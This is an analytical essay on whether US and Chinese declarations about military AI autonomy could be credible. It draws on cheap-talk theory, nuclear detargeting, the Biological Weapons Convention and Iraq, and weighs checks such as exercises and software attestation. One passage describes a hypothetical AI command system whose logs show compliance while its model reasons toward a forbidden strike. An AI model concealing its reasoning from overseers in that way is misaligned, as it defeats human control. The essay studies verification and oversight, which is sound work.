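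Declaring a range instead of an exact step can reveal less and still be useful if the negotiators draw the lines in the right places. A form that gave only "steps 1 to 3" or "steps 4 and 5" for choosing a target would reduce the entry from about 2.3 bits of information to one, but it would still show whether a person had chosen the particular target. A form that grouped steps 3 and 4 together would hide that. The factory sensor in the 1987 treaty worked much like a well-drawn range, since it was meant to show only whether a missile was of the banned type.

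Daley calls a related idea "filterability", meaning that monitors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what they collected and kept. It is uncertain whether this could work against a rival government. Limiting what is disclosed is easier with a written declaration, because whoever writes it decides exactly what to include, though the reader then has to take their word for it.

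Grouping the steps into two bands and sending the form only to the rival would probably give the best balance between safety and information. Declaring only doctrine would be the safest and least informative option, but it is the closest to what China says transparency should be.

### Who has more to lose

Declaring the same kinds of information can hurt one side more than the other. When President Eisenhower proposed mutual reconnaissance flights in 1955, Soviet security depended on keeping Americans unaware of how weak the Soviet Union was, according to War on the Rocks, a website on national security. Moscow therefore had more to hide from the flights than Washington did. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that it is technically harder to monitor small nuclear forces while keeping them secure. A state with five AI systems would probably face the same problem,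 since a rival could study each entry in its declaration much more closely than if there were 500.

The stronger side also has reasons to refuse. Daley argues that early warning about a rival's AI appeals to a country that expects to fall behind, while a country that expects a lasting lead would weaken its advantage by giving such warning. But an open society has less to lose from a declaration, because much about its forces is already public. During the Cold War, American officials thought their country's openness put them at a disadvantage, and Coe and Vaynman say this was why Washington favoured inspections and Moscow resisted them. Reporters have already obtained hundreds of pages of the Pentagon's AI contracts, so an American declaration might reveal less to Beijing than a Chinese one would to Washington.

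China has explained its position on transparency mainly in terms of its nuclear weapons. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) states that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suited to each country's conditions, and that openness about "intentions and policies" is the most useful kind. It presents China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical form of transparency. It does not give a warhead count. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that American intelligence puts the total in the low 600s and thinks it may reach 1,000 by 2030.

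China is this secretive because it fears for the survival of its nuclear force. It wants enough weapons to survive a first strike and retaliate, and a smaller arsenal is safer if the enemy does not know where it is or how it works. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, explains that Beijing has seen most measures to reduce nuclear risk as weakening its ability to retaliate. According to UTS (2025), an Australian university, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang traces the secrecy to China having been the weaker party in its nuclear relationships since 1964.

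The argument applies more strongly to some AI systems than to others. Software for early warning or missile command has far more bearing than a patrol drone on whether China could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Beijing would probably insist on excluding such software from any exchange, and Washington might want to do the same.

China's few arrangements for notifying others fit this preference for keeping control. The same white paper mentions one formal agreement on missile and rocket launches, with Russia, and voluntary notices to other countries. In September 2024, China told some countries in advance that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific. Before a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026, it gave the United States only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to an American official quoted in AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile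 test* (2026). China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026) reports that an American representative in Geneva said the next month that nobody had received more than two hours' notice.

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called the notice a goodwill gesture. He said China had never joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement under which countries announce launches, and so was not bound by it, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'* (2026). In this dispute, Beijing defended its freedom to decide when to notify and how much to say. An AI exchange with a five-day deadline would take that freedom away.

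China does accept some scrutiny. By the end of 2024, according to its white paper, it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, and it says that no other country has received more. It also reports its military spending to the United Nations every year. Coe and Vaynman's theory would explain the contrast, because a chemical factory usually contains far fewer military secrets than a missile base. China would therefore be more likely to accept an exchange that began with AI for logistics or maintenance than one that began with weapons, but such an exchange would cover the systems that worry the United States least.

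Beijing's view may also be changing. Rust describes a 2025 article in which Wu argued that China might become more willing to take part in risk reduction as it grew more confident that its arsenal would survive an attack. But Liang reports that the Pentagon saw no sign of Chinese interest in arms control talks at the end of that year. If Wu is right, the nuclear build-up that worries Washington could also make Beijing less afraid of disclosure.

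### Claiming too much automation

A true declaration could help an enemy, but a state might also declare more autonomy than its systems have. Suppose a small country announces that its coastal missiles will fire by themselves if anyone destroys its command posts, although an officer still has to give the order. An enemy that believed this would have less reason to attack the command posts. But it might also remove a human approval step from its own systems so that its forces could react faster, and the false declaration would then have led to real automation.

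James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, raised a similar concern about nuclear weapons in *Transparency and Strategic Stability* (2012). He argues that greater openness could sometimes make countries less safe, by prompting a rival to build more weapons or by making their use more likely. Even accurate figures could have this effect. If one government learned that most of its rival's drones were already at step 4, it might conclude that it was behind.

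It is unclear how often states bluff in this way. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz, who found plenty of evidence against the common view that Saddam Hussein was deliberately vague about his weapons to deter Iran, and none for it. States can also have reasons to understate what their weapons can do, since a rival that knows about a strength can prepare for it.

Governments would be less likely to exaggerate their weapons' autonomy in a public declaration. China's white paper calls for all relevant weapons to be under human control, and Bessent has reported a similar understanding between Xi and Trump, so either government would be embarrassed to announce that its missiles choose their own targets. Sending the form only to the rival would protect secrets, but it would also make bluffing easier because neither government would have to make the claim publicly.

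Washington and Beijing could discourage exaggeration by borrowing from New START, under which the American and Russian totals were public. Each would publish how many of its declared configurations let software choose the target. A state that exaggerated to its rival would then have to either exaggerate to its own citizens and allies too, or publish a number that its rival could see did not match the private entries.

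## Whether a rival would learn anything from it

Even if Washington and Beijing both accepted the leaks, each would still have to decide how far to believe the other's entries. An entry is useful only if it changes what the reader thinks, and a simple probability calculation shows how much it could.

### How far one declaration moves a belief

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the rules for a Chinese drone require a person to approve every strike. China then declares that "a person approves every strike". The analyst's new estimate should depend on how often a state without such a rule would declare the same thing.

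Suppose 100 states have the rule and 100 don't. If 95% of the states with the rule declared it and 85% of the others falsely claimed to have it, there would be 95 true declarations and 85 false ones. Each declaration would have a 53% chance of being true, up from 50% without it, so the analyst would have learned almost nothing. If checks deterred most of the liars, so that only 30% of the states without the rule claimed to have it, the chance would rise to 76%.

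Making honest states more forthcoming helps far less than deterring false declarations, because a declaration is informative mainly when states without the rule are afraid to make it. If every state with the rule declared it and nothing discouraged the others from lying, the chance would be 54%.

These percentages are invented, and the result also depends on the analyst's starting point. An analyst who began at 20% would end at 22% without the checks and 44% with them, and would probably keep planning for a drone that needs no approval.

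### What cheap talk can convey

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models cheap talk between a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who has to act without knowing it, when the two want different things. In the model, the sender will at best reveal which of several ranges the fact lies in, and the ranges can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer.

To apply this to AI, suppose a system's autonomy lies between 0, where a person does everything, and 1, where software decides everything. The owner knows the exact figure. The reader considers every figure equally likely and wants its estimate to be right. The owner wants the reader's estimate to be 0.05 too low, perhaps to avoid criticism.

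Declaring exact figures would not work. An owner whose true figure is 0.60 wants the reader to believe it is 0.55, so it would declare 0.55. A reader who expected this would add 0.05 to the declared figure, the owner would respond by declaring 0.50, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

Broad categories can work, because a false category would move the reader's estimate much further than the owner wants. With a gap of 0.05, three categories are credible:

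| Declared category | True autonomy | Reader's best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Middle | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

The owner at 0.60 still wants the reader to think 0.55. If it truthfully declares "middle", the reader will think 0.70, which is 0.15 too high. If it falsely declares "low", the reader will think 0.27, which is 0.28 too low, so the owner prefers to tell the truth. An owner on the boundary, at 0.53, would be equally happy with either category, and this condition determines the boundary.

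Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives a rule from the condition. Each category must be wider than the one before it by four times the gap, which is 0.20 here. The three widths are therefore about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. A fourth category would not fit, because even if the narrowest had no width, the other three would need 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, which total 1.20 and exceed the whole scale.

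A neighbour learns least from the reassuring rating, "low", which means only that the system is in the bottom half of the scale or slightly above it. A rating of "high" is fairly precise, because an owner that wants to look restrained would not give it without reason.

A wider gap leaves less to say:

| How much lower the owner wants the estimate to be | Most categories that are credible | Boundaries | Reduction in the reader's average squared error |
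|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

With only one category, every owner would declare the same thing. The last column compares the reader's errors with those of a reader who had no declaration. The result in the first row is surprisingly good for a statement that nobody can check. But negotiators could not choose the boundaries freely. If the gap were 0.10 and the boundary on a form were 0.60, owners slightly above it would tick the lower box. Readers would allow for this, which would tempt owners slightly further up to do the same, and the real boundary would drift to 0.70.

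These are upper limits, because a reader can always ignore declarations, and owners then have no reason to fill them in carefully. Crawford and Sobel showed that before the owner knows its figure, both sides would do best with the largest number of categories, so two governments would have some reason to agree on the form early. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and repaired mistakes in the proof, and the theorem stands.

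### When the assumptions change

The figures above assume that both sides know the size and direction of the gap, that the gap is the same all along the scale, that lying carries no penalty, and that both sides mind a large error much more than a small one. They also assume that autonomy varies smoothly and that the owner declares only one thing.

If the owner wanted to look more automated, like the small country bluffing about its coastal missiles, the boundaries would move to about 0.13 and 0.47, making "high" the vague category and "low" the precise one. A reader who did not know whether the owner wanted to look more or less automated would not know which category to trust.

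An owner may also want to reassure a rival while impressing its own public. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extended the model to two readers and found that a sender who can tell each of them something credible in private can also do so in public. A published declaration could therefore still be informative.

A scale with fixed steps can produce more honest reports than a smooth one. Suppose every real system falls exactly on one step of the five-step autonomy scale, with the steps 0.25 apart. An owner at 0.75 that wanted the reader to think 0.70 could only understate by claiming 0.50, which is much lower than it wants, so it would tell the truth. So would any other owner that wanted to shift the reader's estimate by less than half a step. Wolitzky points out that this breaks down as the steps get finer, because the sender can then lie by a small amount. It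 would also break down for systems that fall between two steps, whose owners could pick the lower one without quite lying. This is a good reason to define the steps by facts that are either true or false, such as whether a person chose the particular target.

For rivals, a gap of 0.05 may be optimistic. If every owner wants the reader to believe that a person approves each strike, whatever its drones do, then a yes-or-no declaration conveys nothing. States that require approval and states that don't would make it equally often, and the analyst's estimate would stay at 50%. Such a declaration is also useless when one side's gain is always the other side's loss, which is nearly true in war. In peacetime the two governments share at least one interest, since neither wants a ship's captain to mistake a malfunctioning drone for an attack.

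Comparisons can be credible even where a single claim is not. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so the buyer has no reason to believe praise for either good on its own, but can believe the seller about which is better. That raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, a state that wanted all its drones to look harmless could credibly say that its naval drones have more freedom than its aircraft, because the comparison makes one group look worse and the other better. But if the state cared even slightly more about its navy's reputation, it would always say that the aircraft had more freedom, and the comparison would no longer be credible.

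### Detargeting: a pledge about a setting

On 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May neither country would aim its long-range nuclear missiles at anyone. The pledge is the closest parallel to an AI declaration because it concerned a computer setting.

A White House (1994) statement explained that each missile could fly to any of several targets in its computer's memory. Three types of American missile would now hold no target. The Minuteman III, an older type whose computer needed some target as a reference, would point at the open ocean. The statement reported only that Russia had described its own measures as comparable.

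When reporters asked about the pledge the same day, an American official said that there would be no verification, that crews could put the targets back within minutes, and that the pledge was a "strategic confidence-building measure" (White House, *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official*, 1994). The question of whether Russia would object to verification had not come up.

Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997) that the detargeting pledge was "entirely cosmetic and symbolic". He said nobody knew for certain what Russia had done. His own research suggested that Russian missiles kept their wartime targets in memory and that the General Staff could restore them with a single order in ten seconds. An American missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean, but a Russian one would automatically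 switch back to its wartime target.

If Blair was right, a Russia planning an attack would have accepted the pledge as readily as a peaceful one, because it would have lost only ten seconds. The pledge therefore gave Americans almost no reason to change their minds about Russian intentions, though many probably did anyway. In his 1995 State of the Union address, Clinton said that "not a single Russian missile is pointed at the children of America". In the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), a debate on the defence budget, the Republican congressman Curt Weldon counted 130 such statements by the president, although the Pentagon had reported to Congress that nobody could verify them. Weldon wanted more money for missile defence, so he had a motive to complain, but he was right that a government can present a rival's unchecked promise as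 fact when it speaks to its own citizens.

Supporters valued the pledge as a symbol of better relations, according to the Arms Control Association, but Washington may have learned more from the talks behind it. The official at the briefing said that the two militaries had discussed in detail how each would change its missiles, and called this astonishing. Officers who explain a procedure to each other have to answer follow-up questions, and it is harder to lie in those answers than to sign a false statement.

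The United States and China also promised, in June 1998, not to aim missiles at each other. The Federation of American Scientists' collection *Mutual Detargeting News* includes a Pentagon briefing from the following week. The spokesman understood that the two sides had not yet worked out any details, and added that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The pledge therefore changed nothing on the American side, and outsiders could not tell whether it changed anything on the Chinese side.

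### Germ weapons and Iraq

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to send each other yearly declarations about laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and related matters. They later added forms on defence research, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes.

The Soviet Union was running a banned programme at the time. The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported that Russian officials, after earlier denials, admitted that forbidden work had gone on from 1946 until March 1992, more than five years after the agreement on declarations. Britain and the United States responded by asking for access. According to a statement in the FAS archive, Russia offered visits in which foreign teams could enter a whole facility, take samples, interview scientists and film. The visits petered out within a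 few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to the foreign teams.

Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, interviewed 53 experts, most of them from national delegations, about how the declarations work. Many worried about false or missing information. Several thought that states share only what they want to and would be unlikely to reveal anything incriminating. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for checking a declaration or asking its author about it, and nobody is assigned to analyse the declarations. In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the members took part. Members submitted 104 declarations in 2023, but only 31 were public.

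The forms are also out of date. According to a UN transcript from August 2025, members last changed them in 2011, and only slightly. Biology has changed a good deal since then, and military AI changes faster than biology. If negotiators wrote a tool field in 2026 and left it alone for 14 years, it would be useless well before then.

Iraq had the opposite problem in 2002, when it told the truth and the governments that mattered didn't believe it. The UN Security Council had demanded a full account of its weapons, and in December Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages denying that it had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The United States dismissed the declaration as false and invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, found no stockpiles. The declaration had gaps, particularly about how Iraq had got rid of its old weapons, but its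 central claim was true.

Washington had some reason to disbelieve Iraq's denial. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995 and obstructed them for years afterwards. An Iraq with weapons would also have denied having them, so the denial alone was not evidence that it had none. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. That was stronger evidence, but a strong suspicion can persist despite a good deal of evidence. An official who was 95% sure that the weapons existed, and thought inspectors would miss real weapons half the time, should still have been about 90% sure after they found nothing.

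A government that starts out this suspicious of its rival's AI would learn little from an honest declaration, even one backed by a few checks. The checks would first need time to build a record, and New START's inspectors had nine years to do that.

### Why satellites help so little

The Congressional Research Service explains that the United States has in the past regarded a treaty as effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Missiles suit this test well because building a large number of them takes years and adding warheads to one takes hours, which gives a satellite or an inspector a chance to notice.

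An operator can change the permissions of a whole fleet of drones in minutes, over the network that already carries routine updates, and the drones look the same afterwards. A satellite can photograph the drones and the building where the operators work, but the images can't show whether the drones have to wait for an operator's approval.

A rival might learn a little more by listening to radio signals. If a drone exchanged no messages with its base between finding a boat and firing at it, nobody could have approved that strike at the time. But a drone that sends encrypted messages throughout its flight could be asking for permission or merely reporting its fuel level.

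Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, attribute the difficulty to the lack of an instrument for AI comparable to those used in missile inspections. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted lookalike by measuring the neutrons from the warheads, and any trained expert could check the reading. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

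Their argument is mainly about predicting what a model will decide, which is harder than checking a declaration. An entry such as "approval of each action" describes the software and procedures around the model. An army could build that approval into the hardware, for example with a separate circuit that releases the missile only when it receives a coded signal from an operator. Removing the circuit from a few hundred drones would take mechanics, parts and time, much like adding warheads to missiles. Inspectors could look for the circuit and test it. Few armies would welcome the extra weight or the risk that an enemy could jam the signal, but a declaration about such a circuit would be easier to believe than one about a software setting.

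Owners can also be wrong about their own systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe a hypothetical command system whose logs show it following procedure perfectly while its underlying model reasons towards a forbidden strike. The owner could sincerely declare that the system only follows orders, and checking the owner's honesty would not reveal the mistake.

### What else could check an AI declaration

Other evidence exists, though each kind has a weakness:

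| Evidence | What it could expose | How a false declaration could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for foreign officers | A system that fires without the declared approval | The host loads different settings for the day |
| Exercises | Strikes that come too fast for the declared reviewers | The army practises in one mode and fights in another |
| Conduct in war | Drones that go on choosing targets without a radio link | The evidence comes too late to prevent the war |
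| Incident reports | An accident that the declared arrangement should have made impossible | The owner reports nothing or blames a malfunction |
| Purchase and training records | A contract for a mode that the owner says it does not have | Most of the records are secret |
| Technical attestation | Software that differs from the version that visitors tested | The owner leaves some drones out of the scheme |

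A demonstration is the easiest to arrange and probably the easiest to fake, since the host controls the software. Visitors would learn more if they could choose a drone from the flight line at short notice, as New START's inspectors chose a missile. Even then, they would know only what that drone did that day. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a paper in which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts noted that AI systems receive frequent updates and may keep changing after deployment. They concluded that armies should keep testing a system for as long as they use it. An exchange would therefore need repeated demonstrations, perhaps after each change to an entry.

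Exercises are harder to fake, because a commander wants the troops to practise what they will do in war. Observers could again check the declared review time against the pace of strikes. If an owner declares at least one minute of review for each strike, but its drones, run from a control centre with room for six officers, hit 40 separate moving targets within ten seconds, then either the declaration is false or the officers approved a class of targets in advance, which the owner should have declared differently. A careful owner could hide the mismatch by slowing its drones down whenever foreigners were watching.

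War would provide the best evidence for checking a declaration. If an enemy jams the radio link and the drones still find and hit moving vehicles, no operator is approving those strikes. The enemy may also recover a crashed drone with the software still in its memory. But a declaration is meant to prevent a war or a misunderstanding, so this evidence mostly helps countries watching someone else's war. A state that has fought recently would find it harder to mislead its neighbours than one that has used its systems only in training.

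If a government declares that an officer approves every shot its patrol drones fire, and one then fires on a fishing boat, either an officer approved the shot or the declaration was wrong. Both answers would embarrass the government, so it would be useful for a rival to ask which is true. The experts behind the CNAS summary suggested that governments and international agencies consider standards for investigating serious incidents with military AI. If the two governments had agreed beforehand which logs an investigation should examine, the drone's owner would find it harder to hand over only the convenient ones.

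Purchase and training records can contradict a declaration without anyone inspecting a drone. An army that claims to have a trained reviewer for every strike must recruit and train reviewers, which leaves traces such as courses, job descriptions and contracts. This check works much better against open societies, as the reporting on the Pentagon's AI contracts shows.

In technical attestation, a chip inside the drone computes a short code, or fingerprint, from the running software and signs it with a secret key. Visitors who had tested one version could keep its fingerprint and later check whether the drone still ran that version, because even a one-letter change to the software would produce a different fingerprint. This would address the problem of settings that change in minutes better than any other check in the table.

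It also has the longest list of difficulties. Neither government would trust a chip that its rival had made. Every harmless bug fix would change the fingerprint, and a signal from each drone would help an enemy count the drones. The code would cover the software but not the officer, who might approve everything without looking. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that there is not yet a computing system that rival states would all trust to make sensitive measurements of one another's weapons.

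A less demanding variant would give the rival no access to the drone. Each day the owner would send only a fingerprint of its drones' logs, which would reveal nothing about their contents. If a drone later sank a boat, the owner could hand over that day's log, and the rival could recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten the log after the sinking. The rival could not confirm that the log was accurate in the first place. The owner could refuse to hand over the log, but the rival would know that it existed.

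No single check looks strong enough, but combining several weak ones raises the chance of exposing a lie. If four independent checks each had a 15% chance of exposing a lie in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 48%. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, because an owner that took trouble to deceive visitors would also guard its records.

### What an unchecked declaration could still do

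A declaration could be worth having even if nobody can check it when it arrives, because later evidence may contradict it. A rival that sees drones attacking under jamming learns that they can do so. If the owner has filed a declaration, the rival also learns whether the owner lied, which affects how it should read the owner's other entries. Entries can also contradict each other without any outside evidence. Before Zapad 2017, RUSI found that the tank and troop numbers Russia had declared did not match, and an AI form with several fields would allow similar comparisons.

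The right to ask questions may be more valuable than the form. Shearer and colleagues found that without any way to follow up, it was hard to tell a lie from a mistake or a mistranslation. Their interviewees wanted follow-up to be collegial and less formal than an accusation, because states might otherwise stop sending declarations. A declaration gives a rival something to ask about. If an owner declares "supervision with power to stop", a rival can ask what happens when the radio link fails, and would learn something from a vague reply. But the right to ask achieves little against a government that is already determined to attack, as Ukraine's unanswered questions of February 2022 show.

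Declarations could also make lying riskier. Suppose a state gains 1 if its false declaration succeeds and loses 4 if somebody exposes it. Lying is then worthwhile only while the chance of exposure is below 20%, so even fairly weak checks might deter it. A declaration would also supply an agreed rule that lets others name and shame a liar. Shoker and colleagues argue that it is easier to lie about a technology that leaves little evidence, and easier still without such rules.

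The weak point is the assumed loss of 4 from exposure. Russia admitted to decades of forbidden work on germ weapons, and the immediate result was a programme of joint visits. Iraq suffered far more after a largely true declaration than Russia did after its false ones. Exposure probably hurts a government most when it still hopes for something from the other side, such as trade or a further agreement, and least in a crisis. Washington and Beijing currently have an economic relationship that both want to manage, so being caught in a lie would do either of them some harm.

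Silence can also be informative. In the first example, a state that declined to declare that a person approves every strike would lower the analyst's belief from 50% to 25%, or to 7% if checks had deterred most of the liars. As with refusals to answer questions under the Vienna Document, this works only if honest states are rarely silent. If 40% of them kept quiet to protect military secrets, silence would lower the belief only to 36%, even with the checks. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, silence meant very little because about half of the members sent nothing, and many of them lacked the staff. A lack of staff would not explain silence from either of two large military powers.

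Keeping up an exchange in bad times can be reassuring for the same reason. Shoker and colleagues mention that during the invasion of Ukraine, when fear of nuclear escalation was high, the American government could at least point to Russia's continuing notices of missile launches. If the notices had stopped, Washington would have had another reason to worry, but only because Russia had been sending them for years.

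Silence would reveal the most if owners could prove their entries. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with older research in which people can withhold facts but not fake them. Suppose five owners have systems at steps 1 to 5 for choosing a target, one at each step, with 1 the most restrained. Each wants to look restrained and could prove its step. If all of them stayed silent, a reader would assume the average, 3, so the owners at 1 and 2 would prove their steps. The reader would then assume that the rest averaged 4, so the owner at 3 would prove its step, and then the owner at 4. Only the owner at 5 would stay silent, and the reader could infer its step from that.

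The specimen declaration has both sides read a withheld step as a 5. That rule would be reasonable in such a world, but it is harsher in the real one, where an owner at step 2 might be unable to prove it, or unable to prove it without showing an enemy how the system works.
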